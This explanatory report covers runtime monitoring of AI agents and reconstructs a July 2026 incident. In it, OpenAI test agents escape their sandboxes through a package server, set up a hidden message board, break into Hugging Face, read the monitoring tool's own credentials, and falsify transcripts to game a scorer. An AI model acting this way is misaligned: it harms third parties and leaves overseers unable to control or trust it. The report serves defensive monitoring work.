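# Runtime Detection of Anomalous AI Agent Behaviour and Its Limits Against New Exploit Chains

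## What runtime monitoring of AI agents is

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means automatically checking what an agent does while it works, so that a person or program can step in before damage spreads. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. The monitor may raise an alarm or block an action.

Most of the method comes from intrusion detection, a branch of computer security that goes back to the 1980s. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of violations, or imminent threats of violation, of security policy.

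Earlier detectors mostly watched people and fairly predictable programs, and their methods are hard to apply to agents. An agent holds real credentials and picks its own steps, and text it reads along the way can redirect it. Research on the problem is also uneven. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found about four on attacks for every one on defences. Two thirds of the papers dealt with inputs to the model, such as deceptive instructions. Fewer than 5% dealt with weaknesses at the level of actions, such as tool misuse or escape from a closed test environment, even though actions are most of what a runtime monitor has to work with.

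### One harmless run, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in an online shop's software. The agent repeats a cycle in which the model writes some reasoning (thought), makes a tool call (action) and reads the result (observation). A tool call is a single request to use a tool, for example to run a command, read a file or query a service. The run might go like this.

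| What the agent does | What the tool-call log shows | What machine, network and login records show |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the shop's tests | The command and its output, with one failure in the date code | A new process that starts a few others and exits |
| Reads three source files and a settings file | File names and contents | Four file reads |
| Installs a missing package | The package's name and the installer's messages | A connection to the package server (time, destination, volume) and a login under the agent's account |
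| Edits one file, reruns the tests, submits the change | The exact edit and a passing test | One changed file and an upload to the code repository |

All of these steps are legitimate, but two look suspicious out of context. The agent opened a settings file that also holds the shop's database password. It then installed a package, which means it fetched code from another machine and ran it. Much malicious software arrives the same way.

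Intrusion detection has traditionally covered the right-hand column. According to Radack (2007) in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a monitor on a single machine can watch network traffic, system logs, running processes, application activity, file access and configuration changes. None of these records shows why an agent took a step. That requires the agent's trajectory, the ordered record of its reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. The trajectory of the test repair has perhaps ten entries. A long-horizon run has many more, spread over hours or days, and the meaning of a step may depend on much earlier ones. For example, if an agent spends a weekend moving a company's records to a new database, deleting the old tables on Sunday is correct only if Friday's backup succeeded.

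Few monitors have access to all the information about a run. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that ignore content and use only counts of the tools an agent called and general features such as the length of the run, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write something. Such a detector would register the test repair as a short run with a few reads and one or two writes, and its input would contain nothing about the password. Another monitor in the same work receives each tool's name and arguments but not the result, so it misses any hostile text the tool returned. At the other extreme, a detector called MindGuard uses the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how strongly each piece of text influences the next. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that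 this limits MindGuard to settings where the operator can look inside the model. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do that.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Command and control, or C2, is the channel through which compromised machines receive instructions and return results. For example, an infected laptop might fetch the same web page every ten minutes and carry out any instructions it finds there. Adversaries commonly imitate normal traffic, according to *Command And Control*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack and defence techniques.

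Data exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of the environment where it belongs, such as copying a customer list from a company's database to a stranger's storage account. MITRE's entry *Exfiltration* describes an adversary trying to steal data, often after compressing or encrypting it. For agents, the definition is better without an adversary, because an agent can move data out simply because it is easier to process elsewhere, and the company still loses control of it.

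A zero-day is a vulnerability that is unknown to those who could fix it when someone first exploits it. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* applies the term to the attack instead of the flaw, but the difference seldom matters. An exploit chain is a series of weaknesses that together give access none of them gives alone. For example, an intruder could use a password left in a public document to open an ordinary account, then use a flaw in the server to turn that account into an administrator's. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by combining exposed credentials with software vulnerabilities.

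### Signatures, rules and baselines

A monitor can look for known attacks, rule violations, or departures from normal behaviour. In practice, these approaches differ in what someone must know before the monitor starts.

Signature detection matches activity against patterns of known attacks, so it depends on someone having already seen and described the attack or one very like it. Scarfone and Mell rate the method as very effective against known threats and largely ineffective against new ones; even changing a file name can defeat a signature written for the old name. They also note that simple signature matching does not track earlier events, so it misses attacks spread over several events when no single event is a clear sign of an attack. Kumar and Spafford (1994), in *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection*, had already proposed fixing this weakness with signatures that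 describe a sequence of events and the conditions under which it amounts to a break-in. But they conceded that the approach looks only for known vulnerabilities and is of little use against unknown future intrusions, a limit that better matching does not remove.

Fixed rules state what is allowed, for example "This agent may connect only to the package server and the code repository." Such a rule applies equally to an old attack, a new one and an honest mistake. Whoever writes it doesn't need to know about attacks, but does need a policy and must foresee what the agent will legitimately have to do. COAST's *Intrusion Classification*, a 1999 page from a security laboratory at Purdue University, calls it pointless to look for intrusions without knowing what is and is not allowed. Strict rules can also flag legitimate work. Kumar and Spafford describe two classic access models, one protecting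 secrecy and one protecting the integrity of data, and observe that a system enforcing both would flag almost any useful operation.

Most agent developers ship rule-based defences, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Many of these check one tool call or one prompt at a time. The paper examines rules about whole sequences of actions as a complement. Such a rule could allow an agent to read a password and to send messages, but forbid it from sending a message to an outside address after reading a password.

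Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline, a description of what is normal for an agent, a task or a system. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a network where web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the internet border in working hours; a much larger share triggers an alert. The main advantage of this method is that it needs no description of any attack. However, it needs an observation period, typically days and sometimes weeks, in which activity is representative and free of attacks, because any malicious activity in that period becomes part of the baseline. A baseline goes out of date if nobody updates it, but one that updates itself can gradually absorb an attack that grows slowly enough. Agents may also use tools that never appeared in the observation period. One of the content-blind detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*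 counts calls only to the tools in its training data, so every count is zero when a run uses only unfamiliar tools.

Rules and baselines are both forms of behavioural detection, since neither requires a known attack pattern. In the test repair, a signature check might compare the downloaded package with a list of known malicious ones. A rule would check that the download came from the approved server, and a baseline might show whether four file reads is normal for a job of this size. Most products combine methods, and the labels in research papers are not a reliable guide to what a detector requires. TraceAegis, which is classed as anomaly detection in the literature, needs labelled templates for each scenario, according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The same paper describes Trajectory Guard as rule-based, whereas *What Standard Evaluations Hide About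 Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* lists it as an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its training data and reproduces unfamiliar data poorly, so the two descriptions imply very different requirements.

### Three causes, one log

If the coding agent reads a file of cloud credentials halfway through its repair and then contacts an outside server it has never used before, there are at least three possible explanations.

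An outsider may have hijacked the agent by planting an instruction in a web page, an email or a bug report, which the agent read as part of its work and followed. This is usually called prompt injection. Hossain and colleagues explain that an injected instruction can change the agent's current goals, and through them its plans and choice of tools, and that the effects may not be noticeable until many actions later. Each of those actions can be an ordinary tool call.

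The person in charge of the agent may also be misusing it. Scarfone and Mell list authorised users who abuse their privileges, or try to gain privileges they lack, among the causes of incidents, and an agent lets such a user act quickly and without tiring. In this case the agent is following instructions, which may even look innocent, such as a request to gather customer records for a report.

In the remaining case, nobody intends harm. The agent has a task, finds the permitted route blocked, and takes a forbidden one. OpenAI gives this account of the July 2026 intrusion. It describes the models' actions as unintended and a byproduct of their attempts to solve the cybersecurity tests they had been set. The older handbooks list malicious software, intruders, dishonest staff, and innocent slips such as mistyping a computer's address. An agent that works hard to get round a barrier to complete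 its assigned task fits none of these categories well.

Process and network records would look the same in all three cases. Distinguishing them requires other evidence: the text the agent read just before its behaviour changed, the user's instructions, and the model's written reasoning. Even then the cause may be unclear, because the reasoning can be incomplete and a dishonest user can word a request carefully. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Suspending the user's account does not fix a poisoned web page, and fixing the page does not stop an agent from bypassing the next obstacle it meets.

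### Unusual is not the same as harmful

"Anomalous" means only "unusual". Anomaly detection assumes that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use of the system, so abnormal use can reveal the exploitation. COAST traces this assumption to Dorothy Denning's 1987 model. It is reasonable, because an intruder who does not know how a system is normally used will probably do something unusual. But Kumar and Spafford pointed out that activity can be intrusive, anomalous, both or neither. For agents, these four cases might look like this.

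| | Unusual | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A coding agent uploads the whole code base to an unknown server | An agent that emails a customer report every Monday sends it, at the usual hour and size, to an address that a fraudster has supplied |
| **Harmless** | Monthly maintenance moves very large files | The test repair |

Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that runs once a month. A two-week observation period can miss it, and the job will then probably set off an alert because it isn't in the baseline. The fraudulent Monday email is more worrying. A subtler version of it can happen over a long run, when each step is ordinary and the steps are harmful only in combination.

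What counts as unusual also depends on who or what is being monitored. Kumar and Spafford gave the example of an employee who uses the computer only between nine and five, so late-night activity on the account might mean an intrusion. Agents can run at any hour, so the time of activity on an agent's account would be very weak evidence of an intrusion.

In research on agents, an "anomaly" is often just a mistake. *TrajAD* (2026) aims to find the step at which a trajectory goes wrong, halt the run before the next step, and let the agent go back and try again. The researchers made its faulty examples by altering good trajectories and continuing them from the altered point. Detecting such errors is useful for reliability, but a high score on these examples is weak evidence that a detector would catch an intruder, who may make no mistakes.

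A monitor's decision to raise an alarm or stay quiet has four possible outcomes. If the activity is harmful, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If the activity is harmless, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence. A detector that flagged everything unusual and nothing else would miss the Monday email and raise a false alarm over the maintenance job, however precisely it measured unusualness. Scarfone and Mell hold that no detector can eliminate both kinds of error and that reducing one usually increases the other. They report that many organisations prefer to have fewer misses and accept more false alarms, so staff spend more time sorting the real alarms from the false ones. People discover false alarms during that sorting, but a miss looks the same as a correct silence at the time, so an operator who counts only alarms cannot tell how much harmful activity the monitor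 has missed.

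## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the alarms it set off

Agents that OpenAI was testing were inside Hugging Face's production systems from Saturday 11 July 2026 until partway through Monday 13 July. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour in late May, and one of the company's monitoring tools had raised an alarm about it on 27 June. Hugging Face's tools also raised alerts during the intrusion. Monitors missed some of the activity, and people misjudged some of the alarms that were raised. All times are in UTC.

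### A hacking test with a shared package server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the classifiers that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, as it explained when it first described the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

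The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet access. OpenAI supplied the software packages they needed through JFrog's Artifactory, which it ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and kept copies, so the agents could reach one service that could reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many workloads used the same Artifactory login and their activity was not kept separate, so an agent could notice which packages others were installing. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the study on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research.

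OpenAI's internal tests contain 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks had a strong reason to look for a way to pass without solving them. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among the 198.

The agents were difficult to monitor because they had instructions to attack software, so exploits and attempts to gain higher privileges were expected. A responder who saw an attack still had to find out whether it was aimed at the intended target.

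### The first warnings

On 7 May, OpenAI started testing an earlier experimental model, which it also did not intend to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. The next day, an agent in a training run needed files from Google Drive that it could not reach. It attacked Artifactory to try to reach the internet. The attack failed, but the agent wrote a file to the server in the process.

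On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein data file, left a note in Artifactory asking whoever had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and added their own. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. The agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability to do this, because the shared login already let them write files.

By 26 May the agents had also found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. This is the first known time a person noticed the behaviour. OpenAI describes it in one sentence and does not say which team it was, what the team concluded or whom it told. Agents kept using Artifactory to communicate, and by 26 June they were exchanging attack techniques there.

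At 20:15 on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get administrator rights. They created accounts for themselves, and within three days they could run their own code on the server.

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which something contacts many machines to see which of them answer on a given network port. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and established that its agents were using Artifactory both as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

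The detector was probably not to blame for this. The alert came at most 28 hours after the agents had taken control of Artifactory, and it led people to the right evaluation. OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call advice. A plausible explanation is that the scanning looked like expected behaviour for an agent in a hacking test. But each agent was supposed to target software in a separate container, and the responders had already found that the agents were going through the package server instead. The responders seem to have missed the new administrator accounts, which OpenAI reports finding only on 5 July.

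Stopping that run alone would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents responsible came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, and they got out through a different flaw. Training had also played a part, and ending one evaluation would not have undone its effects. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the dates from the Black Hat talk, reports that OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June. The model could read messages left by earlier models, and its training coincided with the period when Artifactory offered an unintended route to the internet. The advice of 27 June did cause a delay, however, and the agents kept administrator-level control of the server for another eight days.

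### An outage, a repair and a restart

The volume of agent activity brought Artifactory down late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday in the United States. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50. This time they found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands, which showed that someone or something had full control of the server.

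OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident officially began. The company removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

This was a fast and mostly sensible repair to a compromised server, but it dealt with the agents' means of access without addressing their behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at this point that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use in May. That information did not reach the leaders, so the decision to restart was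 based on an incomplete picture of what had happened.

Closing one flaw left others open. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, but an agent succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the server came back online. By 16:01 that day, agents had a new message board.

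It grew much faster than the old one. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The weekend inside Hugging Face

On 9 July, agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

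The break-in began on Saturday 11 July. At 04:38, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing service to obtain secrets from one of its production machines. They ran their first command there at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines that work as one system).

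At 22:43 that Saturday, a single stolen credential gave access to several internal clusters because someone had mistakenly given its account full administrator rights. The technology company noze reports this in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, its summary of the timeline that Hugging Face released in late July. By the end of the intrusion, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

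Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. According to the timeline's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators reconstructed the actions from logs on the outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The count therefore starts two days before the break-in and omits any actions the investigators could not recover. The two companies' reported times also don't fully agree. noze gives 04:01 on 9 July for the first administrator-level commands on the outside machine, while OpenAI dates its first confirmed code execution there to 08:30.

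The overall pattern is more certain. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, 44% of the total, and traffic on the agents' message board peaked the same day. The count fell to 3,892 on 12 July. Many of the agents' runs ended early that day for reasons METR could not determine, so the drop should not be credited to Hugging Face's defences.

According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security system produced signals during the intrusion, including the tool that collects security logs in one place, but the alerts did not receive the priority they should have had. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, a security vendor's reading of the same timeline, adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Security systems often record a blocked attempt as information only, because the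 defence worked, but these agents kept trying until an attempt succeeded.

noze writes that nothing assembled the separate signals into one picture during the attack, while Kaspersky writes that the correlation engine did detect the attack but failed to get the attention of staff. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its detection to the correlation of signals, which fits Kaspersky's account better. It also says that, as one of the repairs, a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which strongly suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

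The security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an agent that changed routes and rebuilt its access each time defenders closed a path.

The damage to customers was small for an intrusion of this depth. The agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, but METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Some also falsified parts of their transcripts.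 As far as METR understands, the scorer never made the check they expected.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous system of agents but did not know which model the agents used. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations were still active on 19 July.

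At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related activity involving Artifactory's roles. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found both an outside storage account used by the agents and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

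In that first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network but misleading about the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had stopped a week earlier. The alert of 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, and according to OpenAI, those actions played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its role if the agents had stopped after 13 July, though Hugging Face had the server address in its evidence and could eventually have made the connection itself.

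### The length of the delays

The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the breach. The agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, took over Artifactory on 26 June and compromised a Modal customer's application on 9 July. The table dates the breach to the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, at 04:38 on 11 July.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
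|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team notices the message board and forbidden internet access, around 26 May | First leak from Hugging Face | About 46 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | First leak from Hugging Face | About 14 days |
| OpenAI opens an incident over the outage, 5 July, 19:50 | First leak from Hugging Face | 5 days 9 hours |
| First leak from Hugging Face | Last recovered action, 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
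| First leak from Hugging Face | OpenAI's identity alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's identity alert | OpenAI begins to stop the runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First leak from Hugging Face | OpenAI finds the connection, 20 July | About 9 days |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents in less than two and a half days. The agents had taken 13 hours or less to gain administrative access to several clusters, so even the faster of the two companies responded after most of the damage was possible. OpenAI received its first warning more than six weeks before the breach, which should have been ample time, but it took 55 days from that warning to discover that its agents had broken into another company.

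OpenAI's three automated alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all fell on a weekend. There is no public evidence that this affected the advice of 27 June. But agents run through weekends, and at both companies the important events repeatedly happened when the fewest people were likely to be working.

### Where alarms were missing

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. This is fair for 8 to 19 July. Agents were on the public internet for eleven and a half days before an alert led OpenAI to act, and OpenAI mentions no earlier alarm during that time in its account.

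The agents did plenty that monitoring could have noticed. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, which an agent that was only installing a package would have had little reason to make. The agent then found a way out through Artifactory. Over the following days, agents filled a package server with tens of thousands of messages. On 13 July they forged administrator credentials for Artifactory, used them to list its users and permissions, and again set off no alarm that OpenAI has reported.

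One likely reason is that OpenAI had concentrated the systems it already had for reading models' reasoning on staff use of coding agents, and had given less attention to research workloads. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it makes that claim already knowing what to look for.

But Forlini's criticism doesn't fit the weeks before 8 July, because the evidence had already reached people. A team saw the forbidden internet access in May, responders understood in June that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network, and in July the company found an administrator-level compromise. A more sensitive detector would have given them more alerts about behaviour they had already seen and judged tolerable or solved. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an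 earlier response.

Hugging Face's failure was also mostly of this second kind, except that its alerts seem never to have reached a person with enough urgency. Some activity may also have raised no alert at all. Kaspersky writes that a single key registered 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network without triggering an alert, but noze understands the episode as an agent reaching 181 devices that were already registered, which weakens the example.

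### What came out in September

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and reporters soon found earlier incidents. Moon (2026) reported on 12 September, in *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, that in May agents under test at OpenAI had attacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software packages. OpenAI's August report does not describe that attack.

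Four days later, Reuters reported that agents had hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. The story, which CNA carried as *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), relied on researchers who had reviewed the activity. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) adds that the agents hijacked two accounts and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers.

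Part of this was already public. OpenAI had reported that on 13 May an agent searching for a missing file used a Hugging Face token that its owner had accidentally exposed. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed tokens, created a repository with them and set up an application on Hugging Face's site to relay their web traffic. OpenAI's list of events for that day mentions two user accounts, which may be the two in the September stories.

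The researchers' account of the probing adds to OpenAI's report, which describes agents using other people's accounts in May but does not mention them testing Hugging Face's servers for weaknesses. OpenAI also states that the activity of 26 May took place in an unrelated research workload, and that the company has no evidence connecting it with the July intrusion. Like the probing, the July break-in began with specially prepared files, which suggests a possible link but does not show that the later agents knew about the earlier attempts. If the researchers are right, Hugging Face had a possible warning of its own up to 59 days before the breach, in odd files that the account owners had not sent.

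The decision of 27 June remains the least documented part of the incident. OpenAI describes it in one short paragraph, and its table of key events goes from 26 June to 29 June without mentioning the alert. METR could not supply the missing details because its investigation excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and focused on 7 to 13 July, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. CrowdStrike, a security company hired by OpenAI, helped validate key findings but has not published its own account of the decision. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and evaluation.

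## Choosing what to record and checking that the record is true

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from network and identity records, while METR worked out the agents' motives mainly from their written reasoning. No single kind of telemetry (the records a monitor works from) would have supplied both. An operator has to decide what to keep before a run starts, because some information cannot be recovered later. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues, for example, that nobody can in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning faithfully from saved snapshots of its state.

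### Five layers of telemetry

| Layer | What it shows | What it cannot show | Volume and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The agent's stated plan and its reasons for a step | Whether the step happened, or whether the stated reason was the real one | Large; can repeat anything the agent has read, including passwords and personal data |
| Tool calls and results | Each request, its details and the answer the agent received | What a program did after the agent started it | Large when results include whole files; the same private content |
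| Processes and files on the host | Programs started, files opened, privileges gained | The purpose of an action, or which task it served | Very large, since one command can cause thousands of events; file names and commands can expose secrets |
| Network flows | Source, destination, time and amount of data | The content of encrypted traffic, or what a relay did with a request | Small per connection; reveals which outside services people and agents use |
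| Identity and cloud control logs | Logins, new accounts, changes to permissions and cloud machines | Who was really using a credential, or any action that needed no login | Usually small; often tied to named employees |

Suppose the coding agent repairing the online shop's date code needs a missing package. It might note in its reasoning that the test depends on a date library that isn't installed. The tool-call log has the install command and the installer's closing message. On the host, the same command appears as an installer process that starts several others, unpacks an archive and writes perhaps a few hundred files. The network record has a connection from the agent's container to the company's package server and, if that server doesn't already have a copy of the package, another from there to a public registry. The package server logs a login and a download.

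The cloud control log has no entry, because installing a package changes no accounts, permissions or machines. If the log recorded a new administrator account in the same minute, the install would not explain it.

Now suppose the package contains a hidden script that reads the shop's database password. The agent may have no information about the script, so its reasoning and tool call would be the same as before, and the installer could still report success. The host record, however, would show the installer opening the settings file. *Agent-Warden* (2026) explains that tracing built into an application covers only the components that report to it, so it can miss what generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes do. The paper proposes also observing activity from the kernel, the core of the operating system.

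One way to do this is with eBPF, a facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) uses it to watch both the system calls an agent's programs make and the agent's encrypted network traffic, which helps to connect what the agent intended with what the machine did. This monitoring does not rely on the agent's own code. But the sensor still runs on the agent's machine, so its records can no longer be trusted if the agent takes control of that machine. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes.

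Recording and reading everything is expensive. Most of the transcripts METR studied were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). One section of Artifactory's cache held about 20 million files and directories. METR used roughly $400,000 in free AI credits to analyse the material, or about $300 per transcript, although part of that went on the message board and on experiments. An operator could not spend that much on every routine run.

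Detailed records also create a privacy risk. A full transcript of an agent that answers customers' emails contains a second copy of those emails, often in a system that more people can read than the original mailbox. A practical compromise is to record brief facts about every action, such as time, tool, destination and account, and to store the full content separately, with stricter access and a shorter retention period. Investigators can use the brief facts to find the relevant actions, then read the full content if they need it.

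### Tying an action to one agent

An accurate record has limited use if it doesn't show which agent acted. For example, OpenAI's agents shared an Artifactory login, so the account name on a request could not distinguish one agent from hundreds of others. The network address might help identify the agent, but only if each container had its own address and someone had recorded which agent ran in which container, and when.

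Shared services can also hide which agent is behind a connection. If Artifactory, a package server, fetches a page for an agent, the network log at the company's border shows a connection from Artifactory that looks close to its normal work. To trace the connection to the agent, someone has to match it with an earlier request inside the network. OpenAI had designed its sandbox controls partly to guard against "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions", so it knew of the risk before the agents exploited it.

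Stolen credentials are worse because the record then names the wrong person. When agents used exposed tokens at Hugging Face, the requests carried the account name of a user whose only involvement was leaking a token.

The agents had the same difficulty with each other. Anyone could post to their message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. METR found that agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR was also unsure at first whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. It could trace virtually any message to its author only after OpenAI supplied transcripts from nearly all the agents that used the board.

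A separate login for each agent solves much of this, but one agent may work for several people at once. Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise sales figures while Ben asks the same agent to tidy a shared folder. The log shows that the agent opened a salary file, but not whose request led it to do so.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call each such grant of authority a delegation and argue that ordinary logs cannot in general show which delegation is behind an event. *E* is the set of recorded events, *D* is the set of delegations, and *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* links each event to the delegation behind it. If no recorded field depends on *R*, at least two different versions of *R* fit the same log.

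The worked example in the paper doesn't show this. It sorts six events once by trace and once by tool, but the events in the first trace all use the same tool and no other event uses it, so both methods give the same answer. The general result still holds, because it follows almost directly from the assumption that the log contains nothing about delegation. Investigators can often use timing and content to show that one explanation is far more likely than another, but not that it is certain.

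The paper is more useful in explaining why the obvious remedy, putting a session number on every event, is not enough. An agent that hands work to other agents creates separate sessions on separate systems, and retries can spread one delegation over several sessions. A session number also has no hierarchy, so it cannot show that Ana's agent started a helper, which started another helper, all under her authority. Mishra and Sharad propose passing every tool call through a gateway that attaches the delegation and its ancestry at the time of the call and classifies the action as read, write, share or invoke. The gateway does not inspect the content, so it protects privacy fairly well. But it does not judge intent either, so a step caused by a hostile web page would still appear under Ana's delegation.

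*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a good log entry. The entry links a single tool call to the session, the step of the agent's plan, the capability token (a credential that permits a particular action) and the version of the rules that allowed the call. An investigator could then find which calls in a session used a certain token after the plan had changed. A system outside the agent has to issue the identifiers, because an identifier chosen by the agent would be only another claim by the agent.

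### What OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out

The OpenTelemetry project provides common formats for telemetry so that products from different vendors can exchange it. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, labels and a link to the parent operation that caused it. Linked spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating and running an agent, and a companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers calls to models and tools.

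As of April 2026, a span for a tool call had to include the type of operation and, if the call failed, the kind of error. The conventions also recommended including the tool's name and a call identifier. The details of the request and its result were optional, with a warning that both may contain sensitive information. With these defaults, the package install might appear as a call to a tool named "shell" that took four seconds without an error. If the agent used the same tool to print the database password, the entry would look almost identical.

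OpenTelemetry also advises against capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends the compromise described above, storing the content separately and keeping only a reference in the trace. These defaults suit developers looking for slow or broken software, but an operator who adopts them unchanged for security will record when an agent acted and very little about what it did.

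Many operators also save space by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. A sample can show that a service has slowed down, but it may not include the one run in which an agent misused a password. If an operator has set up separate storage for content, OpenTelemetry advises sending the content there whether or not sampling keeps the trace.

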